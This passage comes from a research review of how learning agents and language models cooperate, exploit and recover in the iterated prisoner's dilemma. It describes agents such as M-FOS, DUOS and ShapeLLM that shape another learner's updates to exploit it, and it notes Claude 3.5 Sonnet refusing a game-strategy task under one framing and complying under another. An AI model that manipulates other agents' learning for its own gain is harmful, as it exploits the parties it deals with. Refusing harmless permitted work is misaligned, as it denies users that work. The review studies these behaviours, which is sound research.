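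The comparison between methods used 20 runs at each of several payoff settings. LOLA always found tit for tat when it stored one parameter per state, but never did after a simple linear change to those parameters. POLA kept most of its performance after the same change. With neural networks, LOLA failed when cooperation brought smaller benefits, but POLA still succeeded.

A pair counted here as having found tit for tat if it earned more than 80 per cent of the best possible payoff and each player cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other defected. This definition is loose enough to include two grim-trigger players, who never recover from an accidental defection. It excludes two win-stay, lose-shift players, who recover by cooperating after both defect.

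POLA agents learned to cooperate with probability 0.97 in the first round, 1.00 after CC, 0.05 after CD, 0.97 after DC and 0.01 after DD. The comparison below uses the same equations as before.

| Calculated from the learned probabilities | LOLA | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to CC after one slip | 7.2 | 50 |
| Pairs that reach DD before CC | 5% | 37% |
| Average rounds to CC from DD | 32 | 100 |
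| Pairs that recover before a match with δ = 0.96 ends | 79% | 44% |

POLA learns cooperation more reliably than LOLA but is slower to restore it in this comparison. Its recovery time of 50 rounds is a rough estimate because the source rounds probabilities to two decimal places. If the probability of cooperating after DD were 0.005 instead of 0.01, recovery would take 79 rounds; if it were 0.015, recovery would take 40, which is still far slower than LOLA.

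LOLA's remaining weakness is that it looks only one learning step ahead. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a whole series of matches as one long game. Before each match, an outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent will play, and the other player learns between matches. The outer agent maximises its total payoff over the series, so it can sacrifice points early to influence what the other player learns. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) objects that M-FOS changes the game being played.

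Advantage Alignment, by Juan Duque and colleagues, influences the other player using estimates of how much that player values different moves. LOQA, a related method, models the other player as a Q-learner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published policies in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They succeeded in none of six runs with Advantage Alignment and one of six with LOQA. They had to rebuild Advantage Alignment because no code was available for that experiment, so its failures may be due to their reconstruction.

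### Extortion

An agent that can influence another's learning may use this ability to exploit it. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a memory-one player can enforce the relation

own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P), with χ greater than 1.

An extortion strategy holds a player's gain over mutual defection at χ times its opponent's gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player enforces χ = 3 by cooperating with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, where the first letter is its own last move. An opponent who always defects averages 1 point per round, while one who always cooperates averages 1.91 and gives the extortioner 3.73. A naive learner therefore raises its own payoff by cooperating more, but the extortioner takes three-quarters of the joint gain over mutual defection.

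Extortion hinders recovery because an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and continue until an error occurs.

A shaping agent can exploit a learner that keeps adjusting to the shaper's current behaviour without anticipating how that behaviour will change, but only if the shaper looks far enough ahead to profit from what the learner will do. LOLA looks one step ahead and exploits naive learners only mildly. In Foerster and colleagues' game, LOLA earned −1.28 against a naive learner's −1.54, and both did better than two naive learners playing each other. Two LOLA agents did better still, earning −1.04 each. An agent that assumed it was facing LOLA gained nothing from that assumption, earning −1.17 to LOLA's −1.14.

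Lee and colleagues compared several methods in a tournament with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair of agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. The table shows average payoffs per round against a naive learner. SHAPER is a simplified form of M-FOS with a single recurrent network. The LOLA and POLA agents inferred the opponent's policy from its moves.

| Method | Own payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
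|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA (adapted) | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |

After training against naive learners, M-FOS and SHAPER did poorly against each other, earning 1.42 and 1.35 points respectively. Two copies of M-FOS earned even less than two naive learners. When Lee and colleagues used a version that had trained more and more often against another M-FOS learner, the pair averaged 2.99 points. Whether M-FOS exploits or cooperates thus depends on the partners it trains against.

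### A learned rule for learning

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, uses a trained neural network as the learning rule instead of a rule derived by hand. After each match, the network takes the agent's record of the match and the agent's payoffs as input, and outputs how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes. Its inputs never include the other player's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

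The agent trained on series of 100 matches. At first, its opponent was a copy of itself 40 per cent of the time, a naive learner 40 per cent of the time, and a player that almost always cooperated or almost always defected the other 20 per cent. In six later rounds of training, it also faced opponents trained to exploit it and fixed strategies such as tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

By the end of a series against DUOS, the naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16 per cent. The learner averaged 0.90 points, less than it would have been guaranteed by always defecting. When the researchers replayed the series with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. So DUOS exploits the learner by changing its policy from match to match, while the learner is still responding to the policy it faced in the previous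 match.

Two copies of DUOS started from random policies and were cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end. This is weaker evidence of self-interested cooperation than it seems, because each copy received the average of the two payoffs during self-play training and so gained nothing by exploiting the other. Starting from random policies is also a different problem from overcoming established defection, since random players still cooperate about half the time.

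DUOS had the highest average payoff of the nine methods in the tournament, 2.18 points per round, although it scored less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In Coin Game, a grid game in which players collect coins and can take each other's, the rule it learned was almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule was too restrictive to allow shaping there.

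### Designed reciprocity

Another approach is to build the response to defection into the agent. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich did this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), for games where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. According to Foerster and colleagues, the method trains one policy to cooperate fully and another to defect, then switches between them in tit-for-tat fashion.

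The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained in total by not cooperating. When this estimate passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one defection gains the partner 2 points. A round of mutual defection gives the partner 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, so one round of punishment is enough.

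Unlike with LOLA, this return to cooperation does not depend on what the agent learned about rare states. But if the partner treats the punishment as a new offence, the two may still take turns retaliating. Foerster and colleagues object that hand-written rules for reciprocity limit how widely the method applies. The designer must also be able to specify what full cooperation means in a given game.

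### Cooperation through inference about partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without building in any assumption about how their partners learn. The agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the full history so far of a 100-round match. They can adapt to a partner during the match without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning.

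Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it faced. Across ten runs, agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. This happened with both a standard policy-gradient method and a new method in which the model predicts how a match will continue and favours moves with better predicted payoffs.

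Agents ended in mutual defection if they learned their partner's identity at the start or if they trained only against other learning agents. For agents that normally begin with a pretrained model, training only against learning agents also meant removing the pretraining on random strategies, so a lack of varied partners may not fully explain why they defected.

Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation one step at a time:

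1. An agent that trained only against random memory-one strategies learned to identify each one and find a good response during the match.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a match, and further training reinforced the change until they cooperated.

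Extortion led to cooperation because both agents kept adapting, whereas two fixed extortioners would end in mutual defection. The experiment shows how agents can escape mutual exploitation through training, but not whether the trained agents forgive a defection within a match. An early defection might suggest that the opponent plays randomly, but a defection after 80 rounds of cooperation should be weaker evidence of that. A perturbation test would therefore need to vary when the defection occurs.

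### Opponent shaping with language models

Language models can also learn these games through further training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. The model read a description of the game and the outcome of the last round, then gave its move as a single letter. When two copies were trained independently on their own payoffs, both ended up defecting.

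The researchers then replaced one copy with a shaping agent. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. The shaping agent's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome. Its partner learned after every 20-round match, while the shaping agent learned only after a series of five matches, from the total payoff. The shaping agent could therefore learn which behaviour would change its partner to its own advantage.

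In the ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent led its partner into a pattern that the shaping agent could exploit. In a modified version of the game with stronger incentives to cooperate, the shaping agent promoted cooperation. Using one language model to shape another therefore does not by itself produce mutual cooperation.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche and colleagues, 2025) adapts Advantage Alignment to language models to make them cooperative and hard to exploit. Weis and colleagues count it among the methods that assume something about how the other agent learns.

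### Which methods were tested for recovery?

The main experiments with LOLA, POLA, in-context inference and DUOS did not force a defection after the agents had learned to cooperate. The next table shows the other evidence available for each method.

| Method | What researchers measured | Evidence about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Final policies and payoffs | Learned probabilities imply about 7 rounds after a slip |
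| Consistent LOLA | Total payoff and stability of learning | None from these measures |
| POLA | Cooperation in self-play; response to always defect | Learned probabilities imply roughly 50 rounds after a slip |
| M-FOS | Payoffs against naive learners and in self-play | None from these measures |
| Advantage Alignment | Final policies, which Lee and colleagues could not reproduce | None from these measures |
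| Lerer and Peysakhovich's method | Performance of a hand-written rule | The rule itself specifies a return to cooperation |
| In-context inference | Cooperation over the course of training | Extortioners learned to cooperate; no test after a slip |
| ShapeLLM | Payoffs in 100 matches per trained pair | None from these measures |
| DUOS | Tournament payoffs; cooperation in self-play | Cooperation emerged from random policies; no test after a slip |

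Testing some of these agents for recovery would need no new training. The naive language models in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment are given only the previous outcome, so their probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes are enough to calculate a recovery time. Agents that keep learning between matches, such as DUOS, also need a second test over later matches, because they might restore cooperation within a match and then learn from the defection to cooperate less in the next one.

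## How do language-model agents play the game?

Language models can also play the game from a written description of the rules, without training on it. Researchers have tested them in two ways. In one design, the model receives the history of the match before every round and chooses its next move. In the other, it writes a complete strategy before the match, and the researchers run that strategy as a computer program. A model may behave differently in the two designs, because responding to a partner during a match is a different task from writing a plan.

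### Choosing one move at a time

In *Nicer than Humans* (2024), Nicoló Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each play 100-round matches against opponents that defected at random at various rates. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, while Llama 3 seldom cooperated unless its opponent always did. The researchers also quizzed the models to check that they understood the rules and could read the history of play.

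*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put newer models into seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included tit for tat, grim trigger and a Bayesian program, which estimates what strategy its opponent is using and plays the best response. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance that the match would end after any round, and up to 20 past moves. It had to explain its reasoning and then answer C or D.

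Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average gained copies from one phase to the next. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 63% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 81% |
| 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 47% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 80% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 85% | GPT-4o mini: 88% |
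| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 77% | GPT-4o mini: 87% |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2% | GPT-4o mini: 96% |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 84% | GPT-4o mini: 87% |

When a match has a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the discount factor is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25 respectively. Cooperation requires a factor of at least 0.5 at these payoffs, so a player should defect in the shortest matches, where the chance of ending is 75 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in these matches and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

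Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as becoming more cooperative as matches got shorter, but its 96 per cent cooperation rate doesn't show this. When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player that opens by cooperating and retaliates later will cooperate more often in short matches without changing its strategy. The result does show that GPT-4o mini failed to change its opening move when it should have.

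The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku each cooperated in 96 per cent of moves, and Gemini in 93 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to cooperate after being exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more here because it recognised that its opponents could reciprocate. A simpler explanation is that the tournament no longer included strategies that open with a defection or defect to test their opponent, so a player that retaliates had less to retaliate against.

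### How much survival in a tournament shows

The language models survived to the last phase in every tournament but one. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models are competitive, but the selection rule makes survival easy. It multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounds to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies keeps both if its score is between about 87 and 112 per cent of the average. In the tournament with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 25 per cent chance of ending, no strategy, including the random player, gained or lost a copy in five phases.

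The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and a single result can easily depend on luck, as the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament showed. Luck could explain a difference of one or two copies at the end of a tournament, but the difference in cooperation between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini at a 75 per cent chance of ending is too large for that.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, compared a language model with 240 classical strategies and ten people. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew in advance, or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They report that the model did at least as well as the best classical strategies, including tit for tat, but do not name the model.

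The paper's comparison of the model with people is too inconsistent to use. The introduction says the model adapts more slowly than people when an opponent changes strategy, but in the results table the model takes 3.7 rounds and people take 5.4. The text also says people cooperate more after the change, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model. Some of the payoffs are impossible. A player who cooperates in 81 per cent of rounds can average at most 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 5 = 3.4 points, yet the table lists 4.25 for the model at that rate.

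### Writing a strategy in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write whole strategies, partly because earlier models that chose one move at a time often missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A written strategy also lets a user inspect and test an agent's behaviour before deploying it.

They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt:

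- **Direct:** the prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Disguised:** the prompt describes a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the model learns about the game only after it has written a plan.
- **Self-critique:** the model criticises its answer to the direct prompt and rewrites it.

GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into Python code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy version each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

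Neutral and cooperative strategies behaved almost identically. Most opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit for tat. Aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting. In a separate tournament with 11 standard strategies written by people, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones poorly.

Noise hurt the cooperative strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote under the direct prompt more than those GPT-4o wrote. Without noise, two such strategies earned about 3 points each per round. With noise, GPT-4o's earned 2.62 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earned 2.07, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players would earn at the same error rate. Two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 would earn 2.74, and two players who always cooperate would earn 2.89. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies did better under the disguised prompt, earning 2.51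 with noise, perhaps because a real-world setting makes it more natural to allow for accidents.

### Selection among written strategies

Willis and colleagues next tested the strategies under selection, using a Moran process with 12 players. Each player had a fixed attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and drew a new strategy of that type for every match. Each run continued until only one attitude was left. Some runs started with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. If attitude made no difference to scores, the aggressive players would take over in a third of the balanced runs and two-thirds of the runs they started with eight players.

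Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), an August follow-up, covered models from the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Both studies used 500 runs per condition, up from 100 in the original. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over under the direct, disguised and self-critique prompts, in that order.

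| Model | Balanced start | Balanced start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 13 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 28 | 66 / 35 / 49 | 59 / 60 / 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 14 / 16 | 15 / 17 / 37 | 36 / 41 / 50 | 41 / 61 / 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
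| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 13 / 16 | 42 / 40 / 38 | 37 / 48 / 44 | 75 / 72 / 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 14 / 12 | 44 / 31 / 29 | 19 / 36 / 43 | 77 / 67 / 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 18 / 13 | 28 / 31 / 25 | 17 / 57 / 38 | 59 / 63 / 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 21 / 23 | 35 / 41 / 35 | 45 / 70 / 55 | 72 / 80 / 66 |

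The main finding replicated in all ten models. From a balanced start without noise, aggressive players took over in fewer than a third of runs under every prompt. The harm from noise also replicated. In all 30 combinations of model and prompt, noise raised the share of balanced-start runs that aggressive players took over, and in 11 the share rose above a third. The largest rise, from 1 to 44 per cent, was for Qwen3-Max under the direct prompt.

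In every model, self-critique raised the average payoff of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones, and aggressive players took over balanced, noise-free runs more often than under the direct prompt. Willis and colleagues warn that this could make aggression more viable. But they found that GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved because they cooperated more, so a population these strategies take over is less hostile than the label "aggressive" suggests.

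### When cooperators can displace an aggressive majority

An aggressive majority is easier to displace if its members respond to cooperation. Under the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, but they cooperated about 30 per cent of the time with cooperative strategies. Two aggressive players therefore earned 1 point each per round, while a cooperative player earned 1.89 against an aggressive one. Even two cooperative players among ten others could do well, and the aggressive majority took over in only 12 per cent of runs. These aggressive strategies resemble Lindgren and Verendel's Followers, which defect until another player offers to cooperate.

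With Gemini 2.5 Flash under the disguised prompt, by contrast, aggressive strategies earned 1.29 against each other, while cooperative ones earned 0.99 against them. A small minority of cooperators therefore loses points in most of its matches. The aggressive majority took over in 65 per cent of runs, close to the rate expected by chance.

These runs had no mutation, so they show whether a cooperative minority can spread, not whether one can appear.

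### Differences between companies and laboratories

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that outcomes follow a model's provider more closely than its generation. Outcomes were indeed similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In balanced runs under the direct prompt, aggressive players took over in 4 per cent of runs with the older model and 2 per cent with the newer one, cooperative players in 49 per cent with both, and neutral players in 47 and 49 per cent. But the models' strategies differed. The older model's aggressive strategies cooperated more with each other (21 per cent) than with cooperative strategies (15 per cent), while the newer model's cooperated more with cooperative strategies than with each other.

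The two Google models also differed from each other. From a balanced start under the direct prompt, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent with each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Zúñiga Bolívar cites the earlier tournaments, where Gemini was less cooperative than OpenAI's models, as independent support for a difference between providers. But the tournaments measured whether the models chose to defect, whereas the selection experiments measured how well aggressive strategies competed when the prompt had asked for them.

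Each model in the May experiment also coded its own strategies, so a difference between models could come from how they wrote the code. The August experiment avoided this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of all four Chinese models. Under the direct prompt, the aggressive share of balanced runs ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant. Zúñiga Bolívar infers that cooperative tendencies vary by laboratory and that Chinese models should not be treated as a single group.

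The second conclusion is sounder than the first. The experiment used only one model per laboratory, so it cannot separate the laboratory's influence from the model's. The wording of the prompt also mattered more than the laboratory. Kimi K2.5's aggressive share was 2 per cent under the direct prompt and 18 per cent under the disguised one, a larger gap than between any two of the four models under the direct prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share under the direct prompt but the lowest under the disguised one.

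More runs do not solve this problem, because all 500 runs in a condition draw on the same 75 strategies. They measure precisely how that collection performs, but not how the strategies the model would write if asked again would perform. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limit. Changing the collection can change the results. In the first version of the May paper, two sets of strategies by Gemini 3.1 Pro mistakenly contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75, and completing them changed which attitude won most often in one condition.

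Both papers also count how often the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others. It did so in 10 of 12 combinations for the models in the May paper and 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. (The August paper compares its result with 9 of 12, the figure from before the correction.) This count is not very informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that chance often decides which wins. When DeepSeek V4 recoded about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the count rose from 6 to 9, while no aggressive share moved by more than 4 percentage points. The small change in the aggressive shares is only weakly reassuring, because a check that left nine-tenths of the code unchanged could hardly have moved them far.

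### A network of agents compared with people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used the first design to repeat a large human experiment with LLM agents. Each player had a place in a network and chose one move per round, which applied to all of its neighbours. One network was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

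Cooperating with a cooperator earned 7 points and defecting against one earned 10, while either move earned nothing against a defector. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma because P equals S. A player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is less risky than in the standard game.

Nine open models played on the lattice, and their cooperation rates differed widely, with Qwen3 32B cooperating most. Versions of Llama altered to remove refusal behaviour played differently from the originals. The researchers used Llama 4 (16x17b) for the rest of the experiment because it was closest to the human data, so its similarity to people partly reflects how they chose it.

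Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people, and was similar on the two networks. The agents still cooperated less than people on both networks, and their individual cooperation rates had smaller standard deviations.

| Network | People: average cooperation | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average cooperation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
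|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| Varied network, changing neighbours | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

On the lattice, some people cooperated often and others rarely, whereas most agents stayed close to the average. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest moves. A group of agents can therefore follow a human-like cooperation curve even if its members do not play like people, and a forecast based on that curve could fail once the neighbours or the rules change.

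Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested whether the narrow spread came from their settings. It persisted when they varied the agents' temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern. Giving the agents different personas did not change the results either. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random made the shape of the cooperation curve on the fixed networks more like the human one, but did not make the remaining agents respond as people do.

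### Agents that can talk

The agents in all of these experiments could see each other's moves but could not send messages. The closest evidence on communication comes from Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' simulated orchard, where written messages helped groups of GPT-4 agents in some scenarios but not in the harshest. Messages may therefore help agents coordinate, but the experiment does not show whether an agent in a two-player match would keep a promise to cooperate, or believe one after a defection.

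### Knowledge of the game and sensitivity to the prompt

The models learned about the prisoner's dilemma from their training text. In one explanation, Gemini 2.5 Flash named tit for tat and described it as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", terms from Axelrod's work. A model that cooperates may be repeating well-known advice instead of working out which strategy has the best payoff.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization cannot explain their results, because they varied the chance that a match would end after each round and had models play each other, for which no published answer existed. Their best evidence comes from the tournament where that chance was 75 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash once miscalculated the expected length of a match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, then justified cooperating by saying that the match would be long. This suggests that the written reasoning affected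 the move. But textbooks say that players should defect when the future matters little, so a model could apply that rule from memory after a simple calculation.

They also analysed a sample of about 3,200 explanations, which two other language models classified. Gemini mentioned the length of the match more often than OpenAI's models did, but the paper is inconsistent about how often. It gives 94 and 76 per cent in one place, while its counts elsewhere imply about 70 and 58 per cent. Such correlations cannot show that the reasoning caused the moves. A stronger test would be to change the explanation before the model answers and check whether the move changes.

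Willis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote recognisably game-theoretic strategies when the prompt disguised the game as a negotiation. But the setting affected what the models were willing to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, yet complied when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

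Singh and colleagues tried several wordings in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. This protects against an odd result from one unlucky phrase, but hides how much wording matters. The selection experiments tested every model under several prompts, which shows the variation.

Every tournament and selection experiment here with a published payoff table used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most common values in the literature, so a model that relied on memorised examples would have had its best chance of doing well. Zúñiga Bolívar prompted the Chinese models only in English, and they might write different strategies in Chinese.

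## When do language-model agents restore cooperation after a betrayal?

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested how GPT-4, a model from 2023, responds to a single betrayal. GPT-4 was told that the match would last ten rounds, and the payoffs T, R, P and S were 10, 8, 5 and 0. Its partner, a simple program, defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every round after that.

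Rewording the prompt made little difference. The researchers changed the names and order of the moves and counted payoffs in points, dollars or coins. In all but two of these combinations, the probability that both players cooperated was at most 0.1. Neither cover stories nor longer matches made GPT-4 more forgiving.

GPT-4 looks unforgiving here, but it also scored more by defecting. Its partner cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so nine rounds of defection earned 90 points, compared with 72 for nine rounds of cooperation. Against a tit-for-tat player who slipped in round 1, constant defection would have earned only 10 + 8 × 5 = 50 points. That partner would be a better test, because an agent could not gain by refusing to forgive.

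When researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which is the best reply. In the original test, however, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, whereas a player who reasoned back from the known end of the match would have defected from the start. Its behaviour also did not change in the last round or when the chance of another round varied. It therefore played more like grim trigger than like a player who had worked out the best reply.

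GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when Akata and colleagues told it in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes. Similarly, people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment were much more lenient when a computer sometimes reversed moves. The sentence about mistakes gave GPT-4 a reason to treat the defection as an accident, but it may also have worked as a hint to forgive.

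*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports a similar difficulty restoring cooperation in five-round matches between copies of GPT-4 prompted to be either fair or selfish. Two fair agents cooperated almost all the time, but a fair agent paired with a selfish one cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time. After a round of mutual defection, both types rarely cooperated. Later models may respond differently.

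### How much of the past an agent can see

In longer matches, the effect of a defection may depend on how long the agents can see it in their records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven open models in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to pay into a shared pool
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5, and the lower claim earns a bonus at the other player's expense
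- a trust game, in which two players choose whether to cooperate and their payoffs depend on their roles

Copies of the same model played each other. Before each move, an agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out its reasoning. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and told the agent to maximise its long-run payoff. Each combination of model, game and history length ran three times.

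The paper also gives the actual chance of another round as 99 per cent, with a limit of 500 rounds. If matches had ended at random, they would have lasted about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than 1 per cent would have reached the limit. But all the matches probably ran for 500 rounds, because 756 matches of that length make 378,000 rounds, which matches the paper's approximate count of reasoning texts. Match length matters because an 80-round history is full only after 80 rounds.

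Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In those 18, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. Both extremes came from the trust game, with the smallest fall for Mistral-7B and the largest for GPT-OSS-120B. In the other ten combinations, agents that saw at least two rounds cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time.

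In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less as the history grew. The table shows their cooperation rates with and without written reasoning.

| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | Mistral-7B, reasoning | Mistral-7B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 85.4% | 93.6% | 100% |
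| 10 | 23.4% | 58.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 71.4% | 94.3% | 100% |
| 40 | 12.3% | 30.5% | 91.3% | 100% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 25.3% | 85.3% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1 per cent when it could see two past rounds to 20.6 per cent when it could see 80. Most of the drop came by five rounds, so a short history was enough to disrupt cooperation. The three runs at 80 rounds differed widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

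The other five models cooperated in almost every round once they could see at least one previous round. Liu and colleagues call such combinations of model and game immune to the effect of memory. Because these models rarely defected, their high scores in this game do not show how they would respond to a betrayal.

The researchers suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then remain in the visible history and provoke more retaliation. A shorter history would limit this effect. If two agents see only the last two rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation remove all defections from view, but if they see 80 rounds, they need 80. Agents may also wait for each other to cooperate. With 20 visible rounds of the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B decided to cooperate only after both other players had done so together. If all three players follow that rule, none of them will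 start cooperating.

### Testing the cause of the decline

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the latest two of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, but it rose less when more real rounds were left in place.

This is good evidence that the content of the record matters and that its length alone does not cause the decline. It is not evidence of forgiveness, because the new record showed the agents almost no defections to forgive. The researchers also ran this test only in the trust game, whose incentives differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, a player in one role who defects on a cooperator raises its own payoff from 10 to 20, while the same move in the other role lowers the player's own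 payoff from 10 to 6.

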